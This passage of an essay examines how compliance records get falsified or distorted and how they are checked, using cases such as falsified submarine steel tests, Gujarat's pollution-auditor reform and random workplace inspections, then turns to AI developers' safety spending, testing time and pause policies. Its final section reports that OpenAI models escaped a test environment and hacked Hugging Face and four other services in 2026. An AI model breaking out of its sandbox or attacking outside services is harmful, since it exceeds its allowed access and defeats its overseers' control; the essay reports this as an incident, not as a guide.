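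PG&E, the CPUC's safety staff and a union proposed a settlement of $65 million, of which $60 million would pay for improvements. Peter Allen, the judge, called this "oddly low" and raised it to $110 million, including a $44 million fine. At the legal minimum of $500 for each inaccurate ticket, the penalty would have been about $67.5 million. He also doubted the value of the improvements in the original settlement. The largest item was $41.3 million for 63 extra staff, but PG&E already employed more people to mark pipes than the settlement required, and customers were paying for them.

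### Strength tests on submarine steel

The steel castings in US Navy submarine hulls have to be strong and tough enough to survive events such as a collision. The Navy's leading supplier of these castings was a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which Bradken bought in 2008. The foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified test results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of the castings it made for the Navy. The steel went into 30 submarines, and a judge sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

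Many of the false results were for toughness tests at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Johnson (2020) reports in *Feds* that Thomas told an investigator she may have altered them because she thought testing at such a low temperature was "a stupid requirement". The judge similarly attributed her crime to "pride and ego". Neither explanation involves a bonus or a deadline, although rejecting half of its Navy castings would presumably have cost the foundry a lot of money.

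Inspectors probably missed the fraud because they relied on Thomas's word. She ran the laboratory and certified its results, so the person best placed to question a suspicious figure had invented it. The fraud did not show in the steel's performance either. Low toughness may make no difference until a severe impact, and prosecutors did not allege that any submarine part had failed. The Department of Justice contended that Bradken's internal controls had failed to identify the misconduct. Bradken later created posts to oversee testing and installed a laboratory information system with controls against fraud, which suggests that earlier checks had been weak.

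USNI News' *Navy Has 'Mitigated' Risk of Suspect Steel From Company* says it is unclear whether any of the castings came under the Navy's SUBSAFE programme. If they did, the false certificates would have looked like the signed evidence that SUBSAFE requires.

The fraud came to light in 2017, when the metallurgist preparing to replace Thomas, who was about to retire, noticed suspicious results. Investigators then compared the foundry's internal records with the results Thomas had certified. An outside auditor could have done the same years earlier. About half of the productions had false results, so an auditor who picked five at random would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one. The auditor would still have had to notice the discrepancy, which might have been difficult where someone had altered the original test cards.

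Bradken told the Navy what it had found, but then made misleading statements suggesting that the discrepancies were not fraud. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), this hindered the Navy's investigation. Bradken's $10.8 million settlement was less than the nearly $14 million the Navy had spent by 2022 assessing the parts and the risk to its submarines. The Navy also has to keep monitoring some of the substandard castings.

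### Hand cleaning in front of an auditor

An auditor can record exactly what happens and still produce a misleading figure if people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Researchers call this change in behaviour the Hawthorne effect. It is a particular problem for hospitals that measure hand hygiene by having auditors watch staff on the wards.

Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, measured this effect in two units of a Canadian hospital. For eight months, an electronic system counted every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers. It also tracked the auditors' locations, so the researchers could compare the use of dispensers that an auditor could see with the use of those out of sight.

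| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| The same dispensers, one to five minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| The same dispensers, a week earlier | 1.07 |

The rate rose only after the auditors arrived, so the auditors had not simply chosen busy moments. It rose in the hallways but did not change significantly inside patients' rooms.

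A hospital that reports 90% compliance from visible audits could have a much lower rate for the rest of the day, even if its auditors recorded everything correctly. But this study doesn't justify dividing a hospital's published rate by three, because the system counted how often staff cleaned their hands but not how often they should have, and the two units may not be typical.

### Air pollution on days without monitoring

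Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found a similar effect in American air quality. Under the Clean Air Act, many monitors measure particle pollution on only one day in six, and the schedule is public. Zou used satellite estimates, which also cover the other days, and found that pollution was about 1.6% lower on days when the monitors were running.

Weekly patterns, such as lighter traffic on Sundays, can't explain the gap, because a six-day schedule falls on each day of the week equally often over 42 days. The gap was larger during periods of high pollution, when an area was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

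A warning may help on the day a city issues it, but residents are also exposed to pollution on the other five days. The effect is much smaller than in the hospital, probably because cleaning your hands takes a few seconds, whereas a factory can't easily change its output for a day. Zou's figure also covers all the pollution in an area, including pollution from people who didn't know when the monitors were running.

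### Ontario's surgical checklist

Surgical teams using a safety checklist pause to confirm essentials such as the patient's identity, the planned operation and the instrument count. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced such a checklist. Ontario then made its hospitals adopt the checklist and report publicly how often they used it, and they reported nearly total compliance.

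*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Either change could easily have been due to chance.

One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study that Ontario's hospitals had probably not really been using the checklist. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital. The hospital's records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist meant to be completed before the first incision, but no team completed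 every item, and the teams performed an average of four of the 13.

Evidence from one American hospital can't show what happened in Ontario. Even if Leape is right, his explanation doesn't show that the mandate worked, because Ontario's government wanted fewer deaths, and deaths did not clearly fall despite nearly perfect recorded compliance.

Perhaps teams did do the checks, but the checks prevented few deaths. The 2009 study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so some of its improvement may have had other causes. Ontario's hospitals may also have been doing most of the checks already. The checklist has some support from South Carolina, where Haynes and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, followed 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme. The death rate after surgery at these hospitals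 fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in three years, but it did not fall at other hospitals in the state. However, hospitals that volunteer for a long programme and finish it may be better at improving anyway.

Others objected that the Ontario study was too short, because surgical teams may need more than three months to learn to use a checklist well. The study also could not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Its results were consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death, which would save about 14 lives in every 10,000 operations, to a 3% increase. They were not consistent with deaths falling by nearly half, as they did in the 2009 study, which also measured only the first months of use.

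Most likely, a modestly useful checklist was used carelessly in many operating theatres. The compliance figures can't confirm this, because nearly every hospital reported almost the same number. Someone would have had to watch the operations to find out which teams were doing the checks, and the teams might have been more careful than usual while being watched.

### How targets distort their own measures

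The social scientist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more heavily people rely on a figure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the work it is meant to monitor. PG&E's late tickets fit this description well. A count of late tickets mostly reflects how often staff miss the deadline, until it starts affecting bonuses or making a manager angry. It then also depends on how far staff will go to keep jobs out of the count.

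The distorted figure made PG&E's original problem worse, as its auditors had warned, because the understaffed department was weakening its own case for more staff by reporting it. The drop in the reported total to 44 in 2016 could, on its own, have meant either that the department had nearly solved the problem or that the pressure to hide late tickets had become intense.

Ending the link to bonuses did not solve this, because the director's demand for zero late tickets put supervisors under similar pressure. PG&E executives testified that incentive pay depended instead on the number of times the company's lines were damaged per 1,000 tickets. Damage is harder to hide than lateness, since the excavator usually knows about it. But this rate can fall because excavators send more notices, even if they hit just as many pipes. It also misses most late jobs, because an excavator who digs in an unmarked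 place usually hits nothing.

Abolishing targets would have drawbacks. Pressure to reduce late tickets also led PG&E to expand the workforce that marked its pipes, and a department that nobody holds to its deadlines may keep missing them. Targets are safer when the people they reward or punish do not also keep the records.

Penalties, like bonuses, can distort a figure if they make an honest entry more expensive than a false one. Suppose a utility pays $500 for every late job it admits, and $500 for every late job it conceals and the regulator later finds. If the regulator finds one concealed job in ten, concealing a job costs an average of $50. The penalty for a concealed job would have to exceed $5,000 before admitting it became cheaper. Allen wrote that deliberately falsified tickets deserved more than the $500 minimum, but he used the minimum in his estimate because nobody knew how many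 tickets had been falsified.

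## How errors in compliance records are found

Most of the bad records described so far were discovered by luck or after people had died. The false steel tests in Tacoma were found because the laboratory director was about to retire, and the gaps in the Nimrod safety case became public only after an aircraft caught fire. Organisations can also look for errors deliberately, by remeasuring a sample, visiting without warning, comparing one set of records with another or asking the staff. Some of the best evidence that this works comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial changed who chose and paid pollution auditors and rechecked a fifth of their readings, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

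### Back-checks on a random sample

If a share p of the records is wrong, and a checker picks n of them at random and measures again what they describe, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of records that are wrong | Back-checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of back-checks needed is almost the same for 10,000 records as for 10 million, so even a small inspectorate can test a very large set. But back-checks are much better at finding widespread carelessness than a single falsified weld record. A checker who makes 59 back-checks and finds no errors can conclude that the error rate is probably below 5%, but some of the records may still be false.

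Back-checks can also be used to estimate actual compliance. Suppose that 9,400 of an organisation's 10,000 records are marked "compliant", and that a checker remeasures 50 of those 9,400 and finds 10 false. Since 80% of the sample was correct, an estimated 80% of the 9,400, or 7,520, are correct. Estimated compliance is therefore about 75%, compared with a reported 94%.

With only 50 checks, this estimate is rough. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a share measured in a small sample. If f is the share that was correct and n is the number of checks, the limits are:

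(f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% range, z is 1.96. With f = 0.8 and n = 50, the limits are 67.0% and 88.8%, or about 6,290 to 8,340 compliant records. If the checker made 500 checks and found 100 false entries, the range would narrow to about 7,170 to 7,830. Fifty checks are enough to show that 9,400 is wrong, but not to give a precise replacement. The calculation assumes that the other 600 records, which show non-compliance, are correct. Some of the FDA's out-of-date entries wrongly showed non-compliance, so a careful checker would sample a few of these records too.

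The estimate is unreliable if the sample isn't random. Suppose that half of 9,400 "compliant" entries come from sites near head office, where 5% are false, and half from remote sites, where 35% are false. A checker who visits only the nearby sites would estimate 8,930 compliant records, when the true number is 7,520. Checking more records at the same sites would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias. Errors also tend to cluster by site, so a checker learns much less from 50 records at one site than from 50 at different sites.

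Checking a random sample of records can also miss false entries if the checker relies on the same paperwork as the original record. Suppose 5% of entries are false, but only one false entry in five leaves a sign in the file. The checker can detect errors in only 1% of records, so 59 checks have a 45% chance of finding one, compared with 95% if every false entry were detectable. Reading more files will not help if whoever made the false entry also made the file agree with it.

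### Who paid the auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures air and water pollution. In the original system, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The safeguards were that auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

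*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit. Proper sampling and analysis would have cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, partly because the regulator did not act on them, and lost.

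In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement at 233 randomly chosen plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Another 240 plants kept the existing arrangement.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About $480 on average | $900, fixed in advance |
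| Back-checks | None until late in the second year, without the auditors' knowledge | Unannounced, on a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. These colleges never audited plants in this category, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

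Under ordinary audits, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit, and 7% above it. In back-checks at the same plants, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Under the reformed system, that share fell to about 5%.

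Plants knew when the auditor was coming and may have cleaned up for the day, but this probably explains no more than about 5 of the 29 percentage points. That estimate assumes that plants in the reformed system, which also knew the dates, cleaned up just as much. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution under the reformed one, so the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors.

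### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance.

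The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's pattern of enforcement probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Plants therefore responded to accurate records where they expected the regulator to act on them, and those slightly over the limit had little reason to expect that.

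The size of the effect is uncertain because much of it comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since the plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also very high.

The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors of ordinary plants also became more accurate after a recent back-check, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again. Neither comparison was randomised, so this is weaker evidence than the main result. The parts also probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, for instance, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned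 auditor for a good report.

The reform did not solve the problem of missing records. Each year, roughly 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit, and a checker who samples only filed reports will never select those plants.

Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 but did not implement them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns the auditors. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave the audit fee to later guidelines. They require an agency to monitor the auditors' performance, but do not specify back-checks as part of that duty. Another clause lets auditors take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company they audit), which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.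 The national system could therefore reproduce Gujarat's best-known reform without the other reforms that made it work.

### Inspections without warning

An unannounced inspection shows a site in something closer to its usual state, so it can find equipment switched off that staff turn on only for scheduled audits. It is less useful for checking work done months ago or finding a hazard that appears only at night or under heavy load. An inspector who spends the visit in the office reading files will also miss much of what a surprise visit could reveal.

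Inspections can also make workplaces safer. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the regulator did not inspect. Levine (2012) told Congress that injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The decline seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

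The US Department of Labor rates this evidence as only "moderate". The regulator randomly selected firms for inspection, but the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to pick similar firms for comparison. Inspectors had some discretion, so some of the comparison firms might have been drawn but not inspected. The study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees.

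A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), largely removes the doubt about the comparison group because it used a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% drop. The programme concentrated on workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, so inspecting a typical office would presumably prevent far fewer injuries.

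Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected an inspection to help most, rather than choosing at random. A second trial in Gujarat supports targeting more strongly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and made the extra visits random, but compliance rose only slightly. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that inspectors were more than twice as likely to cite these plants for violations but no more likely to find the extreme polluters, so citations alone would have made the programme look like a success. In simulations based on the trial, inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

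Targeted visits prevent more harm than random ones, but they cannot show how common violations are, because inspectors choose sites they expect to be bad. Targeting also depends on the records that inspectors are supposed to be checking. A firm that hides its injuries may drop off a list based on injury rates, and the low rate at Texas City helped keep inspectors away. A regulator that makes 1,000 visits a year could reserve 100 for randomly chosen sites and use the results to estimate compliance and find out what its targeting misses.

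What inspectors look for probably matters too. California requires employers to have an injury prevention programme, and RAND researchers studied firms that inspectors had cited for breaking this rule. Injuries fell by at least 20% over the next two years at firms cited for a specific failure, such as not training workers or not fixing hazards, according to Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*. But the researchers found no evidence that the state's workplace death rate had fallen after the mandate began, Medical Xpress (2012) reports. This suggests that inspecting specific parts of the programme, such as training, did more than requiring firms to have one. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because inspectors often visit after injuries have risen, when they would tend to fall anyway, and deaths are so rare that a modest improvement could go undetected.

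### Comparing records with another source

Back-checks start from an existing record, so to find events that nobody recorded, an investigator needs a second source, preferably from people with no reason to leave out the same things. Levine and colleagues counted injuries from insurance claims for this reason. OSHA inspectors often find that an employer's injury log is incomplete and order the firm to improve it, so logged injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace becomes safer. Levine notes that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturers more than doubled after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s.

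Comparing two incomplete lists can also give a rough estimate of how many cases are missing from both. Suppose an employer's log has 60 injuries, the insurer has claims for 50, and 30 injuries appear in both. The log contains 60% of the injuries the insurer knows about. If it also contains 60% of all injuries, the true total is 100, and 20 appear on neither list.

This works only if an injury's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. A worker who is afraid of being fired may neither tell the supervisor nor file a claim, which would make the estimate of 100 too low. If one list is copied from the other, matching finds only copying errors. For example, an auditor who compares a head-office database with the site reports used to fill it will catch typing errors and lost entries, but not invented inspections.

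### Patterns that look implausible

A regulator can sometimes detect false records without visiting the site. People who invent measurements often choose figures that are convenient and unlikely to attract attention, so the figures vary less than real ones would. In Gujarat, the auditors reported too few readings above the limit and too few very low ones, probably because writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring.

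Investigators can look for misreported readings by comparing how many fall just below a limit with how many fall just above it. Suppose a plant's true readings near the limit are equally likely to fall on either side. The chance that at least 18 out of 20 would fall below is about 1 in 5,000, so an investigator who sees that pattern has good reason to visit. But a regulator that runs the same test on 20,000 plants with accurate records should expect to flag about four by chance.

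Clustering can also have innocent causes. A plant may clean its smoke just enough to comply, because cleaning it further costs money, or the authorities may have set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. Duflo and colleagues could reject both explanations only because the back-check readings did not cluster in the same way. Statistical tests are therefore an inexpensive way to decide where to send a checker, but weak evidence on their own. They also miss anyone who invents figures with realistic variation or copies genuine readings from a cleaner plant.

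### Reports from staff and inquiries after accidents

Employees can reveal problems that a sample of records would not show, such as an instruction to change the entries or a test that everyone knows to be meaningless. They also see the work on days when no inspector comes. They are more likely to speak up if they are protected from punishment, especially when the report involves their own mistake. According to Levine, about half of the inspections by US federal and state workplace regulators respond to complaints or accidents, so much of the checking already begins with a report.

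Staff usually can't report an error they haven't noticed, and they may stop noticing a shortcut that everyone takes. The number of reports is also a poor measure of compliance, since a site with no reports might be safe, or its staff might be afraid to report errors. Back-checking a sample of the site's records would help show which.

An accident inquiry can find errors that several organisations contributed to, such as the incomplete Nimrod hazard log that two other parties signed off. But it finds them late, and usually only if they bear on the accident. If 1,000 plants falsify the same test and one of them explodes, investigators may discover the false records at that plant but not at the other 999, unless the finding prompts a regulator to check elsewhere.

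### When the inspectorate is short of money

Checking can be worth its cost and still be hard to fund. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, and brought benefits of $7,300. Levine estimates that a random inspection in California saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. His figure assumes that injury costs fell by the full 26%, and it would be much smaller if costs fell only in line with the number of injuries. In both cases, most of the benefit goes to people outside the inspectorate, so the agency doesn't get the savings back to hire more inspectors.

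OSHA and its state partners are responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). If they chose sites at random, the average workplace would go more than a century between visits. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* describes more funding as unlikely because of budget disputes in Congress.

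Cutting an inspectorate can make compliance appear to improve. Suppose it visits 1,000 sites a year and finds violations at 300. After a 40% cut, it visits 600 and finds violations at 180. Recorded violations have fallen by 40%, although violations are as common as before. Publishing the number of visits beside the number of violations would prevent this mistake, provided the inspectorate still chooses sites in the same way. Fewer visits also weaken deterrence. If a regulator becomes half as likely to find a concealed violation, it has to double the penalty to deter concealment as strongly as before.

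India's 2025 audit rules introduce private auditors to supplement government pollution boards that are short of staff and equipment, according to ResponsibleUs' *New Environment Audit Rules 2025 Aim to Boost Transparency and Accountability*. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's is final. This is a sensible safeguard if officials visit the same sites, but a board with too few inspectors will rarely have a second report to compare. Private auditors can replace some of the government's routine visits, but using them increases the need for back-checks.

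An outside body could test a national system with a few hundred back-checks a year, because the number needed hardly depends on the number of records. A small budget could cover this if it were separate from the inspectorate's. A legislature's auditors could do the work, since the agency they examine does not control their budget. They would need to take their own measurements, and to rotate the people who do so, because Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors they check. If the inspectorate has to pay for random checks itself, they are likely to be among the first things it cuts. They find fewer violations per visit than inspections prompted by complaints do, and managers still have to show results with less money.

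## Money, computing power and time for safety at AI developers

In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The team it created for this never received close to that share, according to people familiar with its work, and OpenAI had worded the promise so loosely that outsiders could not check it. AI developers do sometimes give up time and money for safety. In 2026 Anthropic delayed training a new model, and OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models, though both pauses came after its models had escaped their limits.

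### What binds an AI developer

Until 2025, most of the safety duties of AI developers were voluntary commitments. The most detailed are in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. A developer writes its own framework, pays for the work and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can also change the thresholds later and control how its compliance is checked.

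Laws in the EU and California, and one in New York that takes effect in January 2027, make some of these duties binding. They mostly require developers to manage serious risks, describe how they do it and report incidents. None appears to set a minimum for safety spending, staff or computing power.

The EU comes closest through its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). Like any company that doesn't sign, Meta must show by other means that it complies with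 the Act (European Commission, *General FAQ*, 2025).

The safety chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed, in a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that it would apply to between 5 and 15 providers. Many of the signatories therefore probably have no duties under it.

Under Measure 8.2 of the chapter, a company's top management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power "appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models. The teams that evaluate models must also have adequate computing budgets, meaning enough for long, parallel and repeated tests. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, but sets no amount. TD Bank's duty to run an adequate programme left about as much to judgement.

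The code bars the executive who supports and monitors risk management from also running research or product development. Similarly, the Navy engineers who can exempt a submarine part from requirements have no responsibility for cost. But the code does not give the executive a budget, or a veto when the head of research wants chips that safety work needs. Commission staff must also judge whether a company has committed appropriate resources to managing risk. The drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff because they doubted that regulation could succeed without many more technical experts.

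### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would try to solve superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI said it would spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on this effort over the next four years. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

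OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year later, and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team had never received anything near 20%. In its quarterly reviews of computing power, OpenAI gave the team far less than the promised share. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra chips, but senior managers routinely turned the team down.

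This looks like an unfunded mandate inside a single company. OpenAI had announced the pledge publicly but had not set the computing power aside, so the team had to compete for it again every three months. The team also lost its main defender, Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike. As a board member, Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said access to chips then got worse, although another said it had been a problem from the start.

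Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented losing an internal argument. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at about 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

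OpenAI answered the charge in a 2024 letter to US senators. It wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the computing power it had secured to AI safety over several years, that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and that it was still upholding it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected other teams to contribute. However, OpenAIPromised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models. The letter's term "AI safety" is broader, and could include testing the next version of ChatGPT.

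### Why nobody could check the pledge

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the last year. The table shows what each reading would have required if OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Units due in the first ten months | Units due over four years |
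|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 16.7 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 4.2 | 20 |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 0.8 | 20 |

A team with 1.5% of the computing power would have used about 1.3 units in those ten months. OpenAI would have been far behind schedule on the first two readings and ahead on the third. On the third reading, nobody could show before July 2027 that it had broken the pledge.

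The total on which the 20% is calculated is just as uncertain. OpenAI's announcement did not state how much computing power the company had secured, and it is unclear whether this included chips on order. The announcement also fixed the total at its July 2023 level. If the company's computing power doubled every year, an allocation equal to 20% of the total in the first year would be only 2.5% in the fourth. TD Bank's programme similarly shrank relative to the bank as the bank grew. The age of the hardware also matters, because an hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one.

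Most readers in 2023 probably took the pledge to mean that the new team would get the bulk of the 20%. On that reading, OpenAI almost certainly broke it. We don't know whether the company as a whole has devoted the full 20% to safety, and it may well have moved resources to safety work it considered more useful. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote about rigorous testing and learning from experience. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theory about future ones. That change of priorities is defensible, but a company that makes it should be able to say how much computing power each kind of work received.

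### Time for testing

The EU code is more specific about time. It requires that evaluation teams have long enough to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the text gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a minimum, but a developer that allowed three days would presumably have to explain why that was enough.

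In April 2025, three months before the Commission published the code, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both accounts could be true. A computer may now take one night to mark a set of questions that experts once marked by hand over several weeks. Automation helps less when testers are looking for a danger they haven't thought of yet, or when they need to repeat a test because the result was surprising.

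Suppose a test takes two days to run and a fault takes one day to fix. In five days, a team can run the test, fix one fault and run it again. If the second run reveals another fault, the team has to report a doubtful result or ask for a delay. The code's drafters were concerned about such faults and wanted evaluation teams to have engineers who could find software bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. If a hurried team missed such a bug, its results would make the model seem safer than it is.

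A developer can save time by testing a model before training ends, but the testers then examine an earlier version than the one customers will use. Delaying the launch to test the final version avoids this but immediately reduces sales.

### Anthropic's change to its pause rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

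The case for the change is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If its rivals carry on, they will build the most advanced models, and they may be less careful. The company that paused would also lose revenue that pays for its safety research, and some of its influence over industry rules. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives outsiders false confidence, so withdrawing it openly may be more honest.

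The objection is that the new policy no longer requires a pause when competitors are close, which is when the old pledge mattered most. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, so it can in effect grant itself a waiver, much as Navy commanders in Japan could approve waivers for ships they needed at sea.

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, criticises Anthropic on similar grounds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic had called in September for the industry to slow down. He concludes from its October share prospectus that it will, on its own initiative, let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so this one may understate what Anthropic would do in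 an emergency.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks that August, when Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI apparently kept its position in the industry, which weakens the argument that a company cannot pause alone without falling behind. But two weeks is short, and a six-month pause might have done OpenAI far more harm.

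### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting that work resume.

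OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, although smaller runs continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure. It moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, whereas the requests for chips in 2023 and 2024 had not received such priority.

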